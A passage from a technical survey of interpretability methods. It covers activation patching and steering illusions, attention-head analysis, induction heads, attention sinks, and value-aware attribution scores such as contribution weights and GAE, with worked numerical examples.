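The output does not depend on $h_1$. It does depend on $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always 0, so only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output. Patching the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output for $x = 5$, so the network appears to store $x$ along the patched direction, even though the patch never changed $h_3$. The patch changed the output because it used the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs to move $h_2$ away from 0, which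 never happens in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John sat in the park, and John threw the ball to", the model should answer "Mary". To find where the model represents the order of the names, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired output. Patching a direction in one feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole block increased it by 8%. When they patched only the part of the direction that can affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, and still did so in a similar test.

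Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects correct explanations. In the copying network, $h_3$ is supposed to be the correct direction. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full change from 1 to 5. They consider such cases ordinary facts about distributed representations. They also note that the GPT-2 direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure.

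The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, so the rescaled test doesn't distinguish the two. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one. The reply's claim that the test fails in this network is therefore correct, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the directions is artificial there. In GPT-2, the comparison with the whole block is better evidence because it doesn't depend on splitting the direction.

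Tanyel and Ayvaz make this comparison the general standard. For small changes, if patching the whole activation would change it by $\delta$ and the output has gradient $w$, then patching a direction $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(\delta \cdot d)$$

The effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch. With $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole patch has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole patch because it leaves out a part that would have partly reversed the change in output, so the larger effect doesn't mean that the direction isolates the concept better. If $w = (0, 1)$, the whole patch has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is the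 illusion in two dimensions.

DAS often finds such directions because its usual training rewards larger effects. On film-review prompts in a small Qwen model, the direction DAS found moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across 14 models, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of this excess at the last layer.

It is still unclear how often patches succeed through unused pathways in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so any patch that relied on them was using the wrong mechanism. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the planted pathways dominated 81% to 100% of DAS's successes when they caused individual neurons to leave their normal range. Measuring how far the patched activation was from its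 nearest natural neighbour did worse than guessing at spotting these cases in every model.

Liu and Chen's method restricts later neurons to their normal range and checks whether the answer stays the same. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed this check. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task failed when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the main natural directions. The low failure rates are only partly reassuring, because the method is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination of their values is unusual.

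### Steering along lines and curves

Steering adds a vector to an activation to push the output in a chosen direction. The vector is often the difference between two average activations, such as the average for positive reviews minus the average for negative ones. The analyst adds it at several strengths and checks how the output changes. Success shows that the direction can influence the output, but the network may not normally use it. In the copying network, adding to $h_2$ changes the output even though $h_2$ is always 0 in normal operation. The strength also matters, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied features by up to 15.

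Moving an activation in a straight line can also take it out of the set of natural activations when that set is curved. Suppose the natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The midpoint of the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is well inside the circle, while the midpoint along the arc is about (0.71, 0.71).

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested whether this matters in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number had roughly the same mean and spread as the list. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for different means formed a curve. They then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by going halfway towards the average activation for 700:

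$$\tilde{x} = x_{300} + 0.5\,(\bar{x}_{700} - \bar{x}_{300})$$

Moving the activation along a straight line brought the mean of the predictions to 500 but made their spread much too large. When Sarfati and colleagues instead followed a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for intermediate means, the spread stayed much closer to 100. An analyst who had tried only the straight line might have concluded that the model represents mean and spread together, even though the method caused the link.

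The experiments cover only numerical tasks, where it is easy to collect activations for every value along the curve.

### Two features for "green"

Features with almost identical descriptions can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Both responded to text about green and directly raised the logits of words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

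The two features differed in which later features they influenced. Feature A was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which specify colours in web pages and software. Feature B was connected to features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". This suggested that feature A should matter when a prompt asks for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Feature A therefore does affect the output, but only for some questions.

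To see whether such connections help more generally, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates by how likely they were to be that feature, and the researchers scored each ranking as

$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

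where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Text and the output words it raises | 0.446 |
| Text and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Most of the improvement came from the downstream connections. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and ten groups are too few to measure the gain precisely. For a group of five, the scores would correspond to an average rank for the correct feature of about 2.4 with all three kinds of information, 2.8 with the activating text alone, and 3 by guessing. Descriptions and connections can therefore narrow down which features to test, but the analyst still has to intervene on them to see which one changes the answer.

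## Reading attention patterns

A patching experiment can show that information at one position affects the output, but not how it reaches the output. Attention patterns can help trace its route, but the analyst still has to find out why a head attended to a position and what it copied from there.

### Extracting and displaying a pattern

Attention maps are older than the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) displayed the weights of an English-to-French translation network as a grid, with English words along one axis, French words along the other and lighter squares for larger weights. Most of the light squares lay along the diagonal because the two languages largely share word order. The order was reversed for "European Economic Area", where the first word of the French phrase, "zone", matched the last English word, "Area". Three of the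 four published grids came from randomly selected sentences, which made it harder to show only flattering examples.

The transformer BERT-Large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so one input gives 384 attention patterns. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig (2019) introduced BertViz, a tool for browsing them. One view draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, another shows every head as a thumbnail, and a third breaks down the query-key product for one token, entry by entry.

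Analysts can extract the weights with the Transformers library. The setting `output_attentions=True`, described in *Model outputs* in Hugging Face's documentation for the library, returns one array per layer with a weight for every head and every pair of tokens. It is safest to load the model with basic ("eager") attention. According to *Attention backends*, in the same documentation, this version holds the full attention matrix in memory, while faster ones rearrange the computation to avoid storing it. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a 2,000-token prompt yields about 4 billion weights, so it makes sense to save only selected heads or summary statistics.

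In a typical grid, each row belongs to one reading position, so a head that attends to the previous token produces a line just below the diagonal. A vertical stripe means that many positions attend to the same token. That token may be an attention sink, which receives much attention regardless of the text.

Two adjustments make the grid easier to read. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues handle a word split into several tokens by adding up the attention its tokens receive and averaging the attention they give, so that each row still sums to 1. Elhage and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at that position. A weight of 0.7 on a value vector of length 0.1 then counts as 0.07, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 2 counts as 0.4. This helps because heads often attend to a default token with a small value vector when nothing else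 matches.

### Choosing heads and examples

A model can produce hundreds of attention patterns for each text, so an analyst can find one that appears to support almost any idea. Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" or "He". In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" attended more to "doctor", which Vig presents as a possible source of gender bias. Two sentences can suggest this but not establish it. A proper test would swap the order of the two nouns, try other professions and check the other heads.

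Clark and colleagues compared heads more systematically, treating each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a simple classifier that predicts a grammatical link between each word and the word it attends to most. They scored every head on annotated Wall Street Journal text and compared the best one with the best fixed rule, such as "always choose the next word".

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
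| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Noun and determiner ("the", "a") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and particle ("give up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun and the noun modifying it | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The particle head has the highest accuracy, but always choosing the word to the left does almost as well. The direct-object head is much better evidence that a head tracks grammar. No head did well on grammar overall, and the survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) also reports that no single head holds the complete syntactic tree. An analyst should pick the head using one set of sentences and score it on another, as when choosing a layer for a probe.

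Annotated text covers only behaviours that someone thought to label. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for finding out what a head does on ordinary text. The tool plots every head by measures the user selects, because heads with extreme values are often interpretable. For a chosen head, it groups example texts by their largest attention weight and colours each token by the largest weight that token gives to any position. Reading only the strongest examples can make a head look simpler than it is, so the analyst should also sample weaker ones. An earlier tool, *AttentionViz* (2023), also combined many inputs, by plotting their queries and keys together.

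### How an induction head works

Induction heads continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the standard account, two heads in different layers do this together:

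1. At "Sally", the earlier head attends to the previous token and writes into the stream that this token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the later head computes a query for positions that follow an "Aunt".
3. The key at "Sally" contains the information from step 1, so this position gets a high attention score.
4. The later head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt", which raises the logit for "Sally".

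The later head is the induction head. Its key depends on the earlier head's output, an arrangement called K-composition, so a one-layer model can't use this mechanism.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When the sequence repeats, the head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens are useful because a head can't pass by attending to words that usually go together.

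A head that passes the test can do more than copy repeated text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed also helped translate between English, French and German. Another helped label made-up phrases by their pattern. For "January bird", it attended mainly to the earlier phrase "April fish", which also combines a month and an animal, and not to "grey bird". On various similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions.

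A different mechanism can also produce the same attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that in GPT-2, an earlier head finds the first "Aunt" and copies its position to the second. The induction head then moves that position forward by one to find "Sally". Both mechanisms produce the same line on an attention map, so readers can't use the map to distinguish them.

The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the standard account of these heads in a two-layer model with no feed-forward blocks. It replaced every input that the account treats as irrelevant with one from another text. If the account were complete, the model would predict as well as before. Computing the induction heads' outputs entirely from another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and keeping only the original inputs that the account treats as relevant undid just 35% of that increase.

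The account of the values was nearly right, recovering 90% when tested alone, compared with 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries. The induction heads also used the two tokens before the current one and information from other early heads, though their tidy attention patterns gave little sign of this. Versions of the account that included these inputs recovered 86% to 91%.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

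To find out what produced a high attention score, Kamath and colleagues split it up by feature. They use SAEs to write the stream at each position as a sum of feature directions $d_m$ with strengths $f_m$. Since the score is a product of a query and a key, it becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m^{(i)} f_n^{(j)}\; d_m W_Q W_K^\top d_n^\top \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

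The error terms cover whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Each term in the sum is the QK attribution of one pair. Suppose the query position has features for "aunt" (strength 2) and "a name comes next" (strength 1), and the key position has features for "name of an aunt" (strength 3) and "first name" (strength 1). The head's weights might give these attributions:

| Query feature | Key feature | Strengths × weight | Attribution |
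|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | Name of an aunt | 2 × 3 × 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Aunt | First name | 2 × 1 × 0 | 0 |
| A name comes next | Name of an aunt | 1 × 3 × 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A name comes next | First name | 1 × 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 |

The score is 4, and the first pair contributes three quarters of it. In the real "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads combined a general preference for names with a more specific preference for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

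QK attribution explains the score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at other positions. If one position scores 4 after scaling and ten others score 0, the first gets a weight of 85%. If one of those ten scores 5 instead, that weight falls to 26%. An analyst therefore has to examine the competing positions too, including those with negative attributions. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, so part of the score comes from positional information that is not in the residual stream.

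The method is most useful when the attention pattern itself contains the model's decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also responded differently to "18+5=23" and "18+6=23". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

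### Rhymes and the OV circuit

Once the attention weight $a_{ij}$ is known, a head's output is linear in the features at the position it attends to. The amount that feature $n$ at position $j$ adds along an output direction $u$ at position $i$ is

$$a_{ij}\, f_n^{(j)}\; d_n W_V W_O\, u^\top$$

This is the OV attribution. It tells the analyst which features the head copied and what it turned them into.

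A head that matches rhymes in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows why both QK and OV attributions are necessary. In one poem, Luger and colleagues noticed that "gleam" attended strongly to the line break after "dream". This couldn't be ordinary induction, because "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The largest QK attribution paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The largest OV attribution paired "the current token is a line break" with "say a line break". The head matched sounds instead of words, but it copied the next token as an ordinary induction head would.

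Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Analysts commonly search for induction heads by measuring how much attention each head gives to exact repetitions in ordinary text. That score doesn't track fuzzy matching, so analysts who use it alone could overlook these heads.

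### Heads with several behaviours

Earlier work had identified an early-layer head in the same model that helps measure the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it did three apparently unrelated things:

- It attended from one line break to an earlier one, as the earlier work had described.
- It attended from the second part of a long word to the first, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
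- It attended from the end of a year to its beginning, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the model reads as two tokens.

The three behaviours formed separate clusters in PCA plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues treat such plots only as a source of hypotheses. A stronger test would be to build three heads, each performing one of the behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original head.

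When Luger and colleagues put different years into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The QK attributions for individual years had suggested that it would handle every year from 1000 to 1999, all of which this tokenizer splits in the same way. An analyst has to vary the input across its whole range to find such a limit.

Another head, which had seemed to choose answers to multiple-choice questions, also copied relevant content when the model had to label the sentiment of a text or continue a dialogue. On multiple-choice questions, it matched a feature for being about to answer with a feature for the correct option, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were such questions. The features differed between tasks, but the head's key weights mapped several nearly perpendicular ones close together. Luger and colleagues guess that the head has one general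 behaviour, copying whatever the model has marked as relevant, but they remain unsure because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

For both heads, the label from the original task was misleading. A head's behaviour on one task is rarely representative of what it does across all text. The label should therefore name the task, as in "attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions". To justify a broader label, an analyst should count how many of the head's strong attention weights it explains in a random sample of ordinary text.

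A single behaviour may also involve several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features to reproduce what an attention layer does, letting each feature combine the patterns of many heads. When they limited each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They consider this moderate evidence that behaviours are spread across heads. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of such a behaviour in a real language model.

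### Attention to what doesn't belong

Luger and colleagues only partly understand a third head, which often attends between places and people. In one text, it attended from the Knicks, a basketball team, to the player Jason Kidd, but not from the Nets, the team he is best known for. In sentences the researchers then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

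A larger test used 185 generated sentences, each of which listed five cities and stated that all of them were in one country, although one was not. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four in 98% of the sentences, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The head's weights help explain this. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, and subtracted the average query or key from each. They then measured the cosine similarities:

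| Comparison | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

The head turns a positive similarity into a negative one, which lowers the scores of the country's own cities. Softmax then gives the foreign city the weight the others lose, even if its own score doesn't rise. If the country's four cities scored −2 and the foreign one 0, the foreign city would get 65% of the attention among the five.

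This "same-set suppression" describes only part of what the head does. Some of the head's strong examples in ordinary text don't involve places, and others link places in the same region with no odd one out.

In one example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. Nothing about the word "a" explains this, but the text described a trip to Zambia, and the largest QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so a mismatch with Zambia usually raised the attention, but something else must have contributed to the high weight for Ivory Coast.

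The Zambian feature came from an earlier mention of Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues found an earlier head that attended from "a" to this name and wrote the same Zambian features into the stream at "a". The later head then read them there, which is another case of K-composition and an example of the entanglement problem mentioned earlier. Removing the earlier head's output at "a" and remeasuring the attention from "Ivory" would test this explanation directly.

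## Testing whether attention shows what mattered

Attention maps can be misleading because they leave out the values. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their values, simplified to single numbers, are 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0. The tokens then contribute 0.07, 0.50 and −0.05 to the head's output of 0.52. An attention map would highlight the first token, although nearly all of the output comes from the second.

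### The 2019 debate

In 2019, three papers tested whether attention weights explain predictions, mainly in recurrent text classifiers. In these models, an encoder turns each word into a vector that also reflects the surrounding words. Just before the prediction, an attention layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show which words were responsible for a prediction. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged only 0.37 on long film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Attention agreed no better with leave-one-out scores, although gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed noticeably more with each other. When the encoder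 processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

They also searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the network attended to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction. The main exception was hospital records of patients the network classified as diabetic. Those predictions probably depended on a few words, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

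Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. In networks that attend to whole sentences, removing the largest weight changed the predicted class when removing the random one did not in 8% to 12% of cases, depending on the dataset. The reverse was much rarer, but in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal changed the class.

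They then removed attention weights one after another, ranked by either gradient or attention, until the prediction changed. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the encoder, which spreads the evidence from a few words over many vectors.

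Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text. No trained network had produced those weights, so they weren't necessarily an equally good explanation. They proposed four tests:

1. Make all the weights equal. If accuracy barely falls, the network doesn't need attention, and its weights can't explain much. On two news datasets, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets.
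2. Train the network from eight random starts to see how much its attention varies anyway. It varied little on short film reviews but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients less surprising.
3. Give the weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own, and see whether they help it.
4. Train an adversary, a complete network that imitates the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible.

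The adversaries matched the original F1 scores on all four remaining datasets with clearly different attention weights, though this was harder than it had appeared with Jain and Wallace's method. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the adversaries' attention weights in the third test. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
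|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but they don't show that the original network relied on those words. The adversary for short reviews scored 0.815 itself, even though its weights were nearly useless to the simpler network. Its encoder probably moved information between words, so the adversary could attend to the position of an uninformative word and still find the evidence there.

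Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful one and thought that two very different heat maps couldn't both be right. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers an explanation but not the only possible one, and that a merely plausible explanation is enough for some purposes. They agreed that anyone looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious.

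These results carry over only partly to transformers. In the 2019 classifiers, all the network's information about a text passed through the final attention layer. A transformer has hundreds of heads, and the residual stream carries information past each of them, so changing one head's weights without affecting the output shows much less than it did in those classifiers. The mixing problem does carry over, in the form of the entanglement problem described earlier. Basu and Chakraborty more recently tested language models and found that whether attention or gradients did better depended on the task and on the method used to remove words.

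### Attention sinks

Many transformer heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a problem the 2019 papers didn't study. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found these attention sinks throughout the language models they examined, including small ones, and even when the input was random tokens. Sinks appear during training, once a model has learned effectively from enough data. Changing the training data or the loss can move them to another position.

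Softmax is at least part of the cause of attention sinks, because it makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which gives it a high attention score. Its value vector is unusually small, though, so the head copies little from it. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that doesn't make the weights sum to one, models with up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks.

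*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to the interaction of a learned constant in the queries, the first feed-forward block's effect on position information, and the structure of the key weights. However, models that lack any one of these three parts still form sinks, so a remedy designed for one architecture may fail in another.

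Attention sinks make heat maps hard to read. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention on average, so everything else looks faint. Hiding its column and rescaling the rest can mislead by exaggerating the remaining weights. If a head gives 0.90 to the sink and 0.06 and 0.04 to two words, rescaling turns the last two into 0.60 and 0.40, and a nearly idle head appears to focus strongly on those words. Reporting the sink's share next to the rescaled map is safer.

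A small value vector doesn't make a sink irrelevant either. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's predictions steadily got worse. They found that these vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, so they partly cancel what the head copies from elsewhere. For example, suppose the sink's value is −0.5 and the other tokens' values average 1. With a weight of $\alpha$ on the sink, the head's output is

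$$-0.5\alpha + (1 - \alpha) = 1 - 1.5\alpha$$

This is zero at $\alpha = 2/3$, so the head's output is smallest when the sink has only part of the attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in real heads and suggest that sinks cancel the noise from many small attention weights.

### Sinks in image models

In vision transformers, the tokens are patches of an image, so a sink in an empty part of the picture can look like an object of interest. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* compares several models. In DINOv2, four patches in the top left corner receive up to 292 times as much attention as the median patch. Swapping the position information of corner and central patches moved the sink to the centre, so the image content wasn't the cause. In CLIP, the main sink is a special token that summarizes the image, but some patches also become sinks in the middle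 layers. Classification accuracy stayed at about 54% when up to eight of these patches were removed. *TSGate* (2026) mentions an earlier remedy, which adds "register" tokens to absorb the surplus attention.

Diffusion transformers, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps, provide a stronger test of whether sinks are necessary. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) identified each head's most-attended position at every step in Stable Diffusion 3 and blocked attention to it in one layer or three. Across 553 prompts, blocking it did not significantly change automatic scores for how well the images matched the prompts or how much people would like them.

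On 64 prompts, however, blocking the top position for all heads in one layer changed the image about six times as much as blocking a random position (0.347 against 0.053 on a measure of visual difference). Blocking the top 10 or 50 positions also lowered the predicted preference score more than random blocking did. Sinks therefore seem unnecessary for matching the prompt but still influence which image the model produces. The study had no human judges, and its automatic scores could miss errors such as a wrong number of objects.

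*Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that skipping heads with sinks had little effect on the generated videos. By contrast, *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* found hardly any sinks in DiT, an earlier diffusion transformer. This may be because nearly all the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 were text tokens, which DiT doesn't have.

### Accounting for the values

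The simplest correction multiplies each weight by the length of the vector the head would copy:

$$n_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\|v_j W_O\|$$

This extends the adjustment by Elhage and colleagues to include the output matrix. In the opening example, it gives 0.07, 0.50 and 0.05. The second token now ranks first, but the third, which subtracts from the output, appears to add to it.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights also take direction into account. With $h_i$ as the head's output and $\theta_{ij}$ as the angle between that output and $v_j W_O$,

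$$c_{ij} = \frac{h_i \cdot (a_{ij} v_j W_O)}{\|h_i\|^2} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\|v_j W_O\|}{\|h_i\|}\cos\theta_{ij}$$

These weights sum to one and can be negative. In the example they are about 13.5%, 96.2% and −9.6%. A second version uses the combined output of all the layer's heads, so a head with little effect on the layer gets little credit.

To test the scores, Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed value vectors in order of importance from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Contribution weights were consistently better than attention or value norms at identifying both the tokens whose removal harmed predictions most and those the model didn't need. In the main tests, they did not remove sinks. When they allowed sinks to be removed, attention ranked them at the top, and removing them immediately wrecked the models.

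For tokens other than the first, the direction of the value vectors matters more than their length. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in these tokens' contribution weights. Multiplying the attention weights by the relative length of the value vectors raised this to 58%, while multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. The first token's average share in this model was 71% with attention weights, 16% with value norms and 14% with contribution weights. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, however, its share was higher with contribution weights (24%) than with value norms (15%).

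A contribution weight measures a token's share of one layer's output, which may differ from its share of the prediction. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (0, 0.5). Their contribution weights are 97% and 3%, but if later layers use only the second number, the prediction depends entirely on the second token. The weights become extreme when contributions nearly cancel, as when 1 and −0.99 give weights of 100 and −99. Contribution weights also share the entanglement problem.

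### Following attention across layers

Attention rollout tries to trace positions back to the original tokens. It averages the attention patterns of all heads in each layer to get $\bar{A}^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)} \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(I + \bar{A}^{(l)}\big)$$

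Suppose "France" attends to "capital" with an average weight of 0.6 in the first layer, and "is" attends to "France" with 0.8 in the second. The route from "capital" through "France" to "is" gets a score of $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$. Rollout ignores the values and the feed-forward blocks, treats all heads as equally important, and assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally. It also gives the same map for every output.

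A popular variant called Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE) makes the map specific to an output $S$. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative results to zero and averages over the $H$ heads:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = I + G^{(l)}, \qquad G^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(A^{(l,h)} \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^{(l,h)}}\right)^{+}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. GAE then multiplies the layers together as rollout does. For two layers, this gives

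$$\big(I + G^{(2)}\big)\big(I + G^{(1)}\big) = I + G^{(1)} + G^{(2)} + G^{(2)}G^{(1)}$$

In *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that the last term makes no sense. Each entry of $G$ already estimates a contribution to the output. If the output is a length in metres, the entries of $G$ are in metres too, and the last term adds square metres to them.

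GAE still gives reasonable maps because this term is usually tiny. In an image classifier tested on 5,000 photographs, the average entry of $G$ was about 0.00002. In deletion tests, adding up the layers gave almost the same results as the full method. GAE therefore hardly traces indirect routes in this model, although that is the purpose of multiplying the layers. For two other models, Cui and Fan report only that most entries are small, which is weaker evidence.

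In an example with three attention layers, GAE splits the credit between two patches about 49% to 51%. Multiplying all the inputs by 10,000 changes GAE's split to 36% to 64%, even though the attention patterns and each patch's true share stay the same because the model is linear. GAE also omits negative contributions and, like other gradient methods, measures only the effect of small changes.

Cui and Fan's alternative adds up each patch's integrated gradients at the input to every attention layer. They check it only for numerical error, so it is still unclear whether the resulting maps predict what happens when someone changes the image.

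### Intervening on heads

All these scores are predictions that an intervention can test. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that removed whole heads. In BERT, most of the 144 heads made little difference when removed one at a time. The heads with the highest attention weights weren't necessarily the most important. In another study, heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important, while some that attended less strongly to rare words were essential. As with other ablations, a small effect doesn't prove that a head was unused.

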